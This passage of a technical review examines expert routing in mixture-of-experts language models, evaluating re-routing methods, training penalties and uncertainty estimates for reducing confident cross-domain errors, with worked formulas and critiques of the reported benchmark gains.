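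The labels can also mislead, because they describe the probability of the token that came next. Suppose a model gives 30% to the right token and 65% to a wrong one, whichever route it takes. The right token would be classed as fragile, even though the model strongly favours the wrong one. Such cases should be uncommon in text that the model wrote itself, since it seldom picks a token to which it gives a low probability, but the fragile group may contain some. The study therefore provides strong evidence about hard steps in successful reasoning, but very little evidence about TEE in either direction.

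### Why training leaves better routes unused

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the way models learn to route. Training adjusts the routing scores to reduce the loss $C = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct next token. The gate weights of the selected experts add up to one, so raising the score of a selected expert $j$ increases its own weight and reduces the others:

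$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same expert and 0 otherwise. The layer's output $h$, the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, therefore changes by

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\bigl(E_j(x) - h\bigr)$$

and the chain rule gives the effect on the loss:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot \bigl(E_j(x) - h\bigr) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

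Training thus raises an expert's score if shifting the mixture towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. In the toy layer from the first section, expert A outputs (4, 0), expert B outputs (0, 2), and the mixture is about (2.5, 0.8). Suppose the loss falls by one for each unit added to the mixture's first number. The derivative of the loss with respect to the expert's score is then −0.94 for A and +0.94 for B, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. Expert C might have produced (10, 0), a far better output than either, but its derivative is zero because it did not run.

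The zero is exact only if the softmax covers just the selected experts. In models that compute it over all the experts and don't rescale, C's score gets a small correction. But that correction depends on A's and B's outputs, so it carries no information about what C would have produced.

The router can still learn about C from other tokens on which C runs. Yoon and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because routing settles early in training and later updates mostly refine the existing pattern. The usual reward for spreading tokens evenly brings neglected experts into use, but it depends only on how often and how strongly the router favours each expert, not on a comparison of two routes for the same token.

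The explanation fits the measurements, but nobody has yet confirmed it by training a model with the missing comparisons. It would also apply to border cases: if a router learns early to send "net" to experts suited to computer networks, later training will rarely test whether other experts would handle a trawl net better.

### Retraining a single router

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could learn better routes without any change to the experts. They retrained only the router in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, less than 0.001% of each model's parameters. They used just over 2,000 correct solutions per model and concentrated on tokens with a loss above 0.1, meaning a probability below about 90%. For each of these tokens, they sampled alternative routes. If the best alternative predicted the token better than the router's current choice, they trained the router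 to prefer it, with more weight on larger improvements. The update acts only on experts that appear in one of the two routes but not both.

They evaluated the models on 90 problems from two maths competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 160 attempts at each problem. Their measure was pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

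With 40 right answers in 160 attempts, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 69%.

The retrained routers scored slightly higher at most values of $K$, and for part of the range the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and present them as evidence that improvement is possible, not as a practical method. Even that claim may be too strong, because the intervals reflect the randomness of the attempts but not the choice of 90 problems. The study also compares the retrained routers only with the original model, so any extra training on correct solutions could have produced some of the gain.

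The routing itself improved only slightly. The researchers applied the old and new routers to the same text. On fragile tokens, the new router chose the best of 33 routes 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below chance. The average probability of the correct token on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best route widened from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The two sets of fragile tokens differ slightly because the new router also generates new alternatives. Over all tokens, the average probability stayed just under 90%. Retraining one router can apparently make a model slightly more likely to find a right answer, but it left nearly all of the measured gap in place.

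Pass@K is also a flawed measure of error reduction because it rewards variety. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that exploits this without any training. For each token, the method keeps the top-ranked experts (five of the eight active ones in Qwen3-30B-A3B) and draws the rest at random from those ranked down to 32nd. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 85.4% to 91.9%. But these questions have four options, so random guessing would almost always find the right one within 32 tries. Accuracy after a separate verifier has picked one of the 32 answers is a better measure, and it rose from 59.1% to 62.6%.

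Chen and colleagues also found that five models gave about as many right answers with half their usual number of experts when they always chose the most likely next token. The lower-ranked experts therefore seem to contribute little to a model's most likely answer. If that also holds for wrong answers, re-routing that keeps the same top few experts probably wouldn't correct a confident error.

### Counterfactual Routing and "dormant" experts

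In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe Counterfactual Routing, the most direct attempt to reduce false statements by changing which experts the model uses. They suppose that some experts, which they call dormant, hold rare facts but get low routing scores because the router has learned mainly from common patterns. The method requires no training. It changes which experts run and where, but keeps the total number of expert runs about the same.

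It begins by finding the layers that matter most for difficult text. Hu and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 tokens of ordinary web text and labelled the tenth with the highest loss as hard and the tenth with the lowest as easy. They then scaled up the output of one layer at a time by 10% and measured how much the loss rose on each group. The ratio of the two rises, hard over easy, is the layer's score $R_l$. Dividing by the rise on easy tokens is meant to correct for the tendency of disturbances in early layers to grow on their way through the network. A model with $L$ layers that normally runs $k$ experts in each has $Lk$ expert runs to distribute per token, and layer $l$ receives

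$$k_l = \text{round}\!\left(L k \cdot \frac{R_l}{\sum_{m} R_m}\right)$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a layer with an average score keeps its 8 experts. One with a score 50% above average gets 12, and one with half the average gets 4.

The next step estimates how much each expert matters. For every hard token on which an expert ran, the researchers removed it, shared its weight among the others and recorded how much the loss rose. The average rise, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, is the expert's impact $I_i$. When the model is in use, the layer runs the $k_l$ experts with the highest combined score:

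$$\text{score}_i(x) = p_i(x) + 0.1 \cdot I_i$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the router's softmax weight over all the experts. An expert with a low routing score can therefore still run if removing it did a lot of damage elsewhere.

This may not find dormant specialists. Hu and colleagues measured an expert's impact only on tokens for which the router had already selected it, so they have no direct evidence that it would help on tokens the router doesn't send to it. The estimates also rest on very little data. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, so the average expert ran on about six of the 100 hard tokens.

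The bonus may also be larger than they intended. They describe it as a slight push that matters only when the router is unsure, but Chen and colleagues measured the average softmax weights in the same model and found a difference of less than 0.015 between the experts ranked 5th and 32nd. An advantage of 0.15 in impact would be enough to cancel that difference. Since the bonus is the same for every input, the method may just consistently favor a few generally useful experts. It can't choose different ones for fishing nets and computer networks.

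Scores on factual benchmarks did rise. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, FACTOR whether it finds a true statement more likely than altered versions, and TriviaQA general knowledge. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, picking the one true option | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | +1.5 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
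| TruthfulQA, written answers | +3.4 | +16.8 | +2.4 |
| FACTOR, news | +2.5 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| TriviaQA | +1.2 | −0.4 | +3.7 |
| Average | +1.9 | +5.5 | +1.9 |

The average gain across the 18 results is 3.1 points, but about half of it comes from two results, both for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on TruthfulQA. The other 16 average 1.7 points. Hu and colleagues also chose the strength of the bonus on a held-out part of TruthfulQA, so FACTOR and TriviaQA are cleaner tests, and the average gain on those is 1.5 points. A much larger model, with 105 billion parameters, gained between 0.9 and 1.7 points on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, so a modest improvement seems real.

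Of the method's two parts, redistributing experts between layers added 0.4 points on its own for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the impact bonus added 1.3. Two existing techniques that adjust a model's internal signals or output probabilities without changing the routing changed the averages by less than half a point in every model. This supports the idea that expert selection matters, although both techniques came from work on dense models.

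When Hu and colleagues ran random experts within the same budget as a control, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's average factual score fell by only 3.6 points, and its scores on the parts of MMLU fell by four to six. This is puzzling because the same model lost far more on MMLU when Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the "standing committee" in just one layer. Differences in prompting might explain part of this. If they don't, the random selection was probably less disruptive than it sounds.

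The method can also make a model worse at maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 20.0% to 17.5%, losing about an eighth of its correct answers. The score of gpt-oss-20b fell by 1.6 points, while that of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose by 0.8. Hu and colleagues call the intervention safe because the averages over all their general tests moved by less than half a point, but for someone who uses the model for arithmetic, the GSM8K score matters more.

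Counterfactual Routing is closer to TEE than the work of Yoon and colleagues. Its hard tokens come from text that people wrote, so they can include tokens where the model was confidently wrong, along with names and other words that nobody could predict. TruthfulQA is also relevant because it tests common misconceptions, which are fluent and familiar. In one example, the standard model wrongly says that California bars marriage between first cousins, and the re-routed model corrects it. This looks like a small case of TEE, in which the model applied other states' rules to California. However, the example gives only the two answers, so it doesn't show whether the router caused the mistake. Most of the other examples, such as the myth that people use 10% of their brains, involve no second domain.

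The table's row for probability on true answers is probably the most useful here, because a rise means that the model gives less weight to falsehoods, which is what a remedy for confident errors should achieve. For models other than DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the change is about 1.5 points.

### Borrowing routes from similar questions

Another approach adjusts the routing for each new question. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) starts with a reference set of questions that the model already answers correctly. Its best version finds the three reference questions most similar to the new one. It then adjusts the routing weights at the last token in the last five layers, in ten small steps, so that they would work well on those three questions. The model answers the new question with the adjusted weights.

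C3PO raised average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks from 69.9% to 79.2% for OLMoE and from 66.4% to 74.4% for DeepSeekMoE. On MMLU, the most factual of the six, the gains were 7.7 points for OLMoE and 9.2 for DeepSeekMoE. On a set of difficult science questions, OLMoE's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 66.3%. Only 5.1% of its initially correct answers became wrong, so C3PO corrected about 36% of the wrong ones. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, later moved the idea into training, which avoids C3PO's six- to sevenfold increase in computation.

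These gains are much larger than those of Counterfactual Routing, but gains this large did not appear in another team's tests. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, tested C3PO with 100 reference questions per benchmark and had the models write out their reasoning. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 50.9% to 48.1% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 41.8% to 39.8% for Qwen1.5-MoE, and rose by less than a point for OLMoE. On MMLU, OLMoE gained 0.1 points. The original tests used 2,000 to 16,000 reference questions, so C3PO may need a large number of them. It may also work better when the answer is a single letter, because adjusting the last token then directly affects the choice.

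Border cases would be a particular problem for C3PO. It uses a text-embedding model to find similar questions, and the nearest neighbours of "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" would probably be about computer networks. The method would then push the routing further towards the wrong domain. Mars makes the related argument that border cases lie close to the wrong domain and so look familiar to detectors that measure the distance between texts. Nobody has tried C3PO on border cases.

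Su and colleagues add a small adjustment to the routing scores and tune it, without a reference set, so that the model better predicts the prompt and whatever it has written so far. They repeat the tuning after every 128 new tokens. MMLU accuracy rose by 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1.1 for OLMoE and 0.6 for Qwen1.5-MoE. Gains on programming tasks were larger, but the method roughly doubled the time per answer on those tasks.

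Su and colleagues' measurements suggest a risk of confident errors. Routing became more concentrated on a few experts over the course of an answer, and they say the method uses earlier text to "confirm" the choices already made. This should help when the model has interpreted the question correctly. If it has begun to write about throughput when the user meant trawls, better prediction of its own text could entrench the mistake. On the 2025 AIME problems, gpt-oss-20b's answers became more consistent but less varied. The accuracy of a majority vote over eight attempts rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, while the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight fell from 90.0% to 86.7%.

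The researchers tested a change of subject by placing examples from unrelated fields, such as general knowledge, before a programming task, and the method still improved on the standard model. But a programming task after a few general-knowledge questions is easy to recognise as new, unlike a borderline case.

### Errors that no route can correct

Li and colleagues also estimated how well their models could do with ideal routing, using the correct answers to adjust the routing weights. This raised OLMoE's MMLU score from 57.8% to 72.2%. They attribute the difference to poor expert selection, but using the correct answers inflates this figure, as it does the gaps that Yoon and colleagues report. The adjustment may simply force the model to choose the known answer. A useful control would be to adjust the weights toward a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model chose that option just as often,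 the gain would reveal little about the model's knowledge.

Even with this advantage, OLMoE got 27.8% of the questions wrong. The search may have missed some routes that work, but for many of these questions the model probably has no expert that can answer them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only retrieve what a model learned in training. For a coverage-induced error, re-routing would replace one unsuitable set of experts with another, and the new answer could be just as fluent.

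## Can training penalties stop a router from sending inputs to the wrong domain?

Re-routing works around a trained router's choices, but developers can instead change what the router learns by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalties in common use cannot prevent TEE because none of them depends on whether the chosen expert suits the token. Some newer penalties take account of what the experts compute and have raised benchmark accuracy by about a point, but the experiments did not count cross-domain errors.

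### Penalties that ignore suitability

Without a penalty, a router tends to favour a few experts. These get most of the training and improve, which makes the router favour them more, while the others learn little. The usual remedy is the load-balancing loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives in its common form:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, \bar{p}_i$$

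Here $f_i$ is the share of a batch's expert selections that go to expert $i$, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average softmax weight the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the counts behind $f_i$ do not change smoothly with the router's scores, so the loss trains the router only through $\bar{p}_i$. If four experts share the tokens equally, the loss is $\alpha$. If every token goes to one expert with an average weight of 0.97, the loss is almost $4\alpha$.

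A layer might have two experts, one good with trawl nets and the other with computer networks, and receive a batch with equal numbers of tokens on each subject. Each expert gets half the batch whether the router sends every token to the right expert or every token to the wrong one, so the balancing loss is the same. Similarly, in the image-and-text model of *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022), the router could bring a balancing loss within 0.5% of its minimum by spreading the image tokens evenly while the layer dropped every text token.

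Bias-based balancing pursues the same goal without a loss. The router adds an offset $b_i$ to each expert's score, for the selection only, and a fixed rule adjusts the offset after each batch:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma \,\text{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

An underused expert's offset rises by a small step $\gamma$, and an overused expert's falls by the same amount. In the toy layer from the first section, expert C missed the cutoff by 0.1. With steps of 0.001, C would overtake B after about 100 batches of underuse if B's offset stayed the same, regardless of what either expert is good at. In *Affinity Is Not Enough*, Wong (2026) notes that this rule tracks how often an expert runs, not how accurate it is.

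The router z-loss has another purpose, which is to keep the scores from growing so large that they make training numerically unstable. For each token it is

$$L_z = \Bigl(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}\Bigr)^2$$

In a blog post on experiments with models of about 50 billion parameters, Li, Jin and colleagues argue that people widely mistake the z-loss for a balancing tool. They report that, at high strength, it made the last layer collapse onto a few experts. The z-loss also penalises scores that are all very negative. For the toy layer, it rises from 7.8 to 52 if every score drops by 10. It therefore discourages the uniformly low scores that Mars's proposed coverage term would use to recognise inputs that no expert suits.

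Entropy terms control how concentrated the routing is. The entropy of a token's routing weights,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

is zero when one expert has all the weight and highest when all the experts have equal weight. Penalising entropy sharpens the routing and rewarding it spreads the routing out; Bayesian routers use a related term as a prior. The toy layer's entropy is 1.15, out of a possible 1.39, and it would still be 1.15 if the best and worst experts swapped weights.

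All of these rules use only scores, weights and counts. The main training loss depends on the right answer, but the penalties add no information about it.

The load-balancing formula does not support Mars's further claim that load balancing pushes routers towards concentrated weights and so hides their uncertainty. When the experts share the tokens equally, the loss is the same however concentrated each token's weights are. Xu, Deng and Zeng also point out that individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while the total load stays even.

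### Does balancing make experts less specialised?

A penalty that ignores which experts suit an input could still do harm if it made the experts more alike. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that even load suits the hardware, but the model may need to use its experts unevenly, in which case a strong balancing loss interferes with learning the language.

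Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, also describe specialisation as conflicting with load-balancing losses, but their experiment points to a different cause. They built a model with one vision expert and one text expert, and forced the two to specialise by training on one kind of data at a time. When they then fine-tuned the model, the standard multimodal loss overwrote this structure and left representations grouped by image or text but not by concept.

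Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) tested this more directly in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They trained two billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with bias-based balancing and the other with the load-balancing loss and the z-loss. They measured the cosine similarity between the router's rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first, middle and last MoE layers, it averaged 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with bias-based balancing, and 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the losses. They attribute the higher similarity to the load-balancing loss adjusting every expert's row for every token, even if the expert did not run, so that whatever most tokens have in common accumulates in all the rows.

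It is less clear that this damages the routing. A component shared by every row raises all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the routing. The model with the losses also predicted text almost as well as the other model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.54 against 20.40 on held-out web text. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the two losses, since the z-loss adjusts every row too. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026) found nearly perpendicular rows, with an average absolute similarity of 0.15, in a model they had trained with the load-balancing loss.

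Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that a simplified router trained only to balance its load learns to ignore any direction shared by all the inputs in a batch, because using it would favour the same experts for every input. If the whole batch is about one subject, that direction could represent the subject. In real training, they expect the router to give less weight to shared directions without ignoring them completely.

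*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that strongly distinct experts can, in principle, still divide the tokens equally. In practice, load balance may have little to do with specialisation. In *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues trained routers on mixtures of text-classification tasks and measured how much of each expert's training signal came from its main task. Two load-balancing losses reduced the variance in load by 67% and 73%, but the main task's share stayed at 44%.

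More variety among the active experts doesn't guarantee better answers. An emotion-recognition model in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) effectively used only 1.88 of its seven experts. A change to the router's input restored the variety but did not improve accuracy.

### Mars's boundary term

Mars proposes a penalty for inputs at domain borders, where an input is equally far from several experts' centres but the router still concentrates its weight on one of them. Spreading the weight would activate the other experts, so the system could check whether they disagree.

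The proposal exists only in words, and Mars does not define a centre or say how equal the distances must be. One plausible formula is

$$L_{\text{boundary}}(x) = e^{-(d_2 - d_1)/\delta}\left(1 - \frac{H(q)}{\log 2}\right)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the input to the nearest and second-nearest centres, $\delta$ is a tolerance, and $q$ holds the router's weights for those two experts, rescaled to add up to one. The first factor is 1 at an exact tie and shrinks as the distances diverge. The second is 0 when the two experts have equal weight and approaches 1 as one of them takes everything.

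Here is the formula at work with $\delta = 0.5$ and three experts, for computer networks, fishing and cookery, in that order:

| Input | Distances | Router's weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, one-sided routing | 1.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Tie, even routing | 1.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 | 0 |
| Fishing question that resembles networking | 0.5, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.035 |

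The first case is the one Mars has in mind, but it may hardly ever occur. Suppose the centres are the router's own rows $r_i$. Without offsets, a score and a distance are then two views of the same quantity:

$$s_i = r_i \cdot x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x\|^2 + \|r_i\|^2 - \|x - r_i\|^2\right)$$

If the rows have equal length, equal distances give equal scores and therefore equal weights, so the penalty is always zero at an exact tie. Near a tie, the penalty depends on the scale of the distances, because the gap between the two scores is $(d_2^2 - d_1^2)/2$. Distances of 1.0 and 1.5 give a penalty of 0.02, while 10.0 and 10.5 give 0.35. The term would then act mainly on inputs that the tolerance treats as ties but the router separates clearly, which makes it a general penalty on decisive routing.

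A centre could instead be the average of the tokens an expert has received, but this probably wouldn't change much. When Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned rows with running averages of these tokens, perplexity on the training text rose by only 2.6%, so much of what a router learns seems to be such averages. The penalty would have more effect if developers computed the centres from labelled text on each domain, which is feasible in models such as FlexOlmo, where each expert has a subject.

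The term acts only on inputs near a tie, so the number of such inputs also limits its effect. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, shows that for a softmax over all $N$ experts, if the top expert leads by $\Delta$, the others together have a weight of at most $(N-1)e^{-\Delta}$. With three experts and a lead of 4, that is under 4%. Away from ties, it is therefore normal for one expert to get nearly all the weight, and the term does not change this.

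Ties are not a reliable sign of a domain border either. Li, Jin and colleagues found that routers in early layers tend to have weak preferences, and that several experts respond to similar tokens. Ahrac and colleagues compared tokens by the gap between the router's scores for the last expert selected and the first one left out. With learned routers, the average loss was only 0.005 higher for tokens with the narrowest gaps than for those with the widest. Near-ties in ordinary text are apparently almost harmless, although this average is weak evidence about rare cases at a domain border.

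The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. According to Mars, border cases lie close to the wrong domain, so they are not ties. The fishing question gets a twentieth of the penalty that a tie would get for the same routing. Raising $\delta$ to 5 would increase its penalty to 0.52, but a genuine networking question at the same distances would get the same penalty, so the distances cannot be used to tell the two apart. Mars reports no test of the term.

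### Penalties that depend on the experts

The expert-router coupling loss of Lv and colleagues compares the router's rows with what the experts compute. It treats each expert's row as a stand-in for the tokens that expert receives. At each training step, it perturbs the row with a little random noise, passes it through the first weight matrix of every expert and records the length of each result. Call the response of expert $j$ to row $i$ $M_{ij}$. The loss is then

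$$L_{\text{ERC}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \Bigl[\max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0)\Bigr]$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, now sets how far an expert's response to its own row must exceed the others. It is zero when every expert responds most strongly to its own row and every row gets its strongest response from its own expert, by the required margin. Suppose expert A responds to its own row with 5 and to B's with 3, while B responds to its own with 4 and to A's with 6. With $\alpha = 1$, B's response to A's row is too high by 1 compared with A's response to that row, and by 2 compared with B's response to its own. The loss is 3/4.

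Lv and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without this loss. In models with 15 billion parameters, which ran 8 of 256 experts per layer, the loss raised scores on all eight listed benchmarks, by an average of 1.3 points. Gains ranged from 0.4 points on competition maths to 2.2 on AGI-Eval, a collection of human exams, and the TriviaQA score rose by 1.9. The loss slowed training by less than 1%, adds no computation when the model is run and left the load balance almost unchanged. A simpler alternative, forcing the rows to be perpendicular, gave only limited gains in a smaller model. More specialisation was not always better, as too strict a value of $\alpha$ reduced the benefit.

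This is reasonable evidence that a closer match between router and experts helps on average. It doesn't show that a closer match would prevent TEE, because the length of a response measures how strongly an expert reacts, not whether it is right. If networking experts react strongly to the fishing question, as Mars supposes, matching the router to that reaction could make it favor the wrong experts more strongly. Some matching also exists without the loss, as Ahrac and colleagues found in three open models, where experts with higher routing scores respond more strongly.

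Li, Du and colleagues use a signal that does depend on the right answer. For each small group of training examples $m$, they compute the gradient $g_m$, the direction in which the examples would change an expert's weights. They then reward the router for giving the same expert examples with compatible gradients:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\bigl\|\sum_m p_{mk}\, g_m\bigr\|^2}{\sum_m p_{mk} + \epsilon}$$

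Here $p_{mk}$ is the average routing weight of group $m$ for expert $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients that point the same way add up, and opposing ones cancel. In one of the paper's examples, three gradients of length 1 are divided between two experts. The first two are closely aligned, with an inner product of 0.9, and the third has an inner product of 0.2 with each. Assigning the aligned pair to the same expert gives a score of 2.9, while either other pairing gives 2.2.

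In principle, the extra loss could separate similar-looking inputs from different domains, because a trawl net and a computer network need different continuations and so may produce conflicting gradients. Adding the loss raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, whether the researchers trained the whole model or froze most of it. In the mostly frozen models, the share of each expert's training signal that came from its main task rose from 44% to 56%. But separating tasks can't fully explain the better accuracy, because models trained on a single task also gained 0.9 points.

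One of the datasets, PAWS, contains many sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings. These pairs come from a single task, so they don't test routing between domains. The method is also limited on new inputs because gradients are available only in training, when the right answer is known. After training, the router can use only the token's representation.

Developers can also use known input categories to guide routing. *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs* (2026) adds a training term that encourages groups of experts to specialise in images or text. Across four models, the average gain was 0.9% on multimodal tasks and 4.2% on language-only tasks. A penalty can therefore make a router follow a given division of the inputs, but images and text are much less alike than the inputs a router is likely to confuse.

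### Tracking which experts have been right

Wong proposes a router that keeps a record of each expert's accuracy. After each batch, it updates a running average of the expert's squared error, $\hat\sigma_i^2$, and multiplies the expert's routing score by

$$\Pi_i = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_i^2 + 0.0001}$$

In the main test, four simulated experts with different amounts of noise predicted a number. With fixed noise levels, the new router finished with an error of 0.0734, compared with 0.0815 for an ordinary router. In a second test, the best and worst experts swapped noise levels halfway through. The new router ranked the two correctly within 20 steps and finished with an error of 0.0733, compared with 0.1544 for the ordinary router.

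These gains come from experts whose overall reliability differs. A specialist that commits TEE is reliable overall and wrong only at the border. Suppose its squared error is 0.01 on 98% of its inputs and 1.0 on the other 2%. Its average error is about 0.03, which gives it a multiplier of 33, while a generalist with an error of 0.1 on everything gets 10. The router would then favour the specialist even more, including on the 2% where its error is ten times the generalist's. If two experts both score −1, multiplying also gives the more reliable one the lower score. In a language model, the router couldn't track each expert's error, because a single expert makes no prediction of its own.

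In the paper's headline result, the weight on the correct expert at a switch between domains rose from 0.006 to 0.748. This rise came from giving the router a memory of earlier tokens and a predictor of the next one, and reliability tracking contributed nothing. The switch also came at the same position in every sequence, so the router could succeed by learning that position. In a real language model, the router's input already reflects the earlier text.

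### Training the model to separate look-alikes

Mars's other training proposal, contrastive domain learning, changes the representation. If similar representations get similar experts, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, the two kinds of net need different representations before any router can reliably separate them. Contrastive training takes an example $x$, a partner $x^+$ from the same domain and a look-alike $x^-$ from another, and reduces

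$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(x,\,x^+)/T}}{e^{\text{sim}(x,\,x^+)/T} + e^{\text{sim}(x,\,x^-)/T}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $T$ is a temperature. Let $x$ be the question about the net, in a conversation about trawling. Its partner is a sentence about hauling in a catch, and the look-alike is a sentence about network traffic. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, with $T = 0.1$, the loss is 5.0. If training reverses them, it falls to 0.007.

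Of the penalties here, this one fits TEE best because it targets the confusion directly. But someone has to find the look-alike inputs and label their domains, and separating the pairs in the training set may not help with pairs that nobody thought to include. The penalty could equally be applied to a dense model.

Some of the contrastive methods for MoE models that Lv and colleagues discuss push the outputs of different experts apart, and the perpendicular-row penalty pushes the router's rows apart. Lv and colleagues' own loss also resembles contrastive learning, but it contrasts experts and rows. None of these methods trains a router on pairs of look-alike inputs from different domains, so they provide no evidence on whether Mars's version works.

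### What the experiments measured

| Penalty or method | Outcomes measured | Cross-domain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss, bias-based balancing | Perplexity, accuracy, load balance, similarity of router rows | Not measured |
| Router z-loss | Load balance and specialisation | Not measured |
| Entropy term | None: Li, Du and colleagues include one in their theory but set its strength to zero | Not measured |
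| Mars's boundary term | None | Not measured |
| Expert-router coupling | Benchmark accuracy, load balance, cost | Not measured |
| Gradient alignment | Classification accuracy, load balance, specialisation | Not measured |
| Modality term | Benchmark performance, communication cost | Not measured |
| Reliability tracking | Prediction error in a toy task | Only the weight on the correct expert at a domain switch, in a toy task |
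| Contrastive domain training | None for routers | Not measured |

The accuracy gains cannot replace the missing measurement. If border cases made up 1% of a benchmark, correcting all of them would add at most one percentage point, and a method could gain the same amount on ordinary questions without correcting any border cases.

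## Does uncertainty in the routing reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A router that picks unsuitable experts could still provide a warning if its scores became less certain on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have built routers that estimate this uncertainty. On multiple-choice tests, the estimates separate medicine and law from elementary science fairly well, but separate one set of school science questions from another much less well. That is a problem for TEE, which concerns inputs that look familiar. The entropy of the model's final answer also provides much of the same warning without a special router.

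### Giving each routing score a range

The entropy of the routing weights is the warning signal that takes the least compute. But weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, out of a possible 1.10, whether the router is right about a question on computer networks or wrong about one on a trawl net. Like the gate weights, entropy cannot show that all the experts fit badly.

Variational Routing, the method of Li and Wicker, estimates how uncertain each score is. Write $s_0 = W_r x$ for the scores of the original router. A small added network reads the token's representation $x$ and produces a shift $\delta$ and a covariance table $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each expert's score, and the other entries describe which scores tend to rise and fall together. The scores then follow a bell-shaped distribution instead of having fixed values:

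$$q(s \mid x) = \mathcal{N}(s_0 + \delta,\ \Sigma)$$

Training adjusts the added network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[\log p(y \mid s, x)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(s \mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(s_0, I)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the correct answer $y$ when the model routes with randomly drawn scores. It favours a small variance wherever random changes to the routing would spoil the answer. The second term penalises departures from a default distribution, which is centred on the original scores and gives each one a variance of 1. For bell curves, the penalty has an exact form:

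$$D_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\|\delta\|^2 + \text{tr}\,\Sigma - \log|\Sigma| - N\bigr)$$

The squared shift keeps the new scores close to the original ones. The trace, $\text{tr}\,\Sigma$, is the sum of the variances and penalizes large ones, while the determinant term, which contains $|\Sigma|$, penalizes small ones. For a single unshifted score, the penalty is zero at a variance of 1, 0.32 at a variance of 0.25 and 0.81 at a variance of 4. The constant $\beta$, usually 0.01 or 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty.

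This objective ties the variance to how much harm random routing does on the training questions. Training includes no unfamiliar questions, so the objective doesn't directly reward a larger variance on them. The variance may still rise on them, depending on how the added network extrapolates, but only testing can show whether it does.

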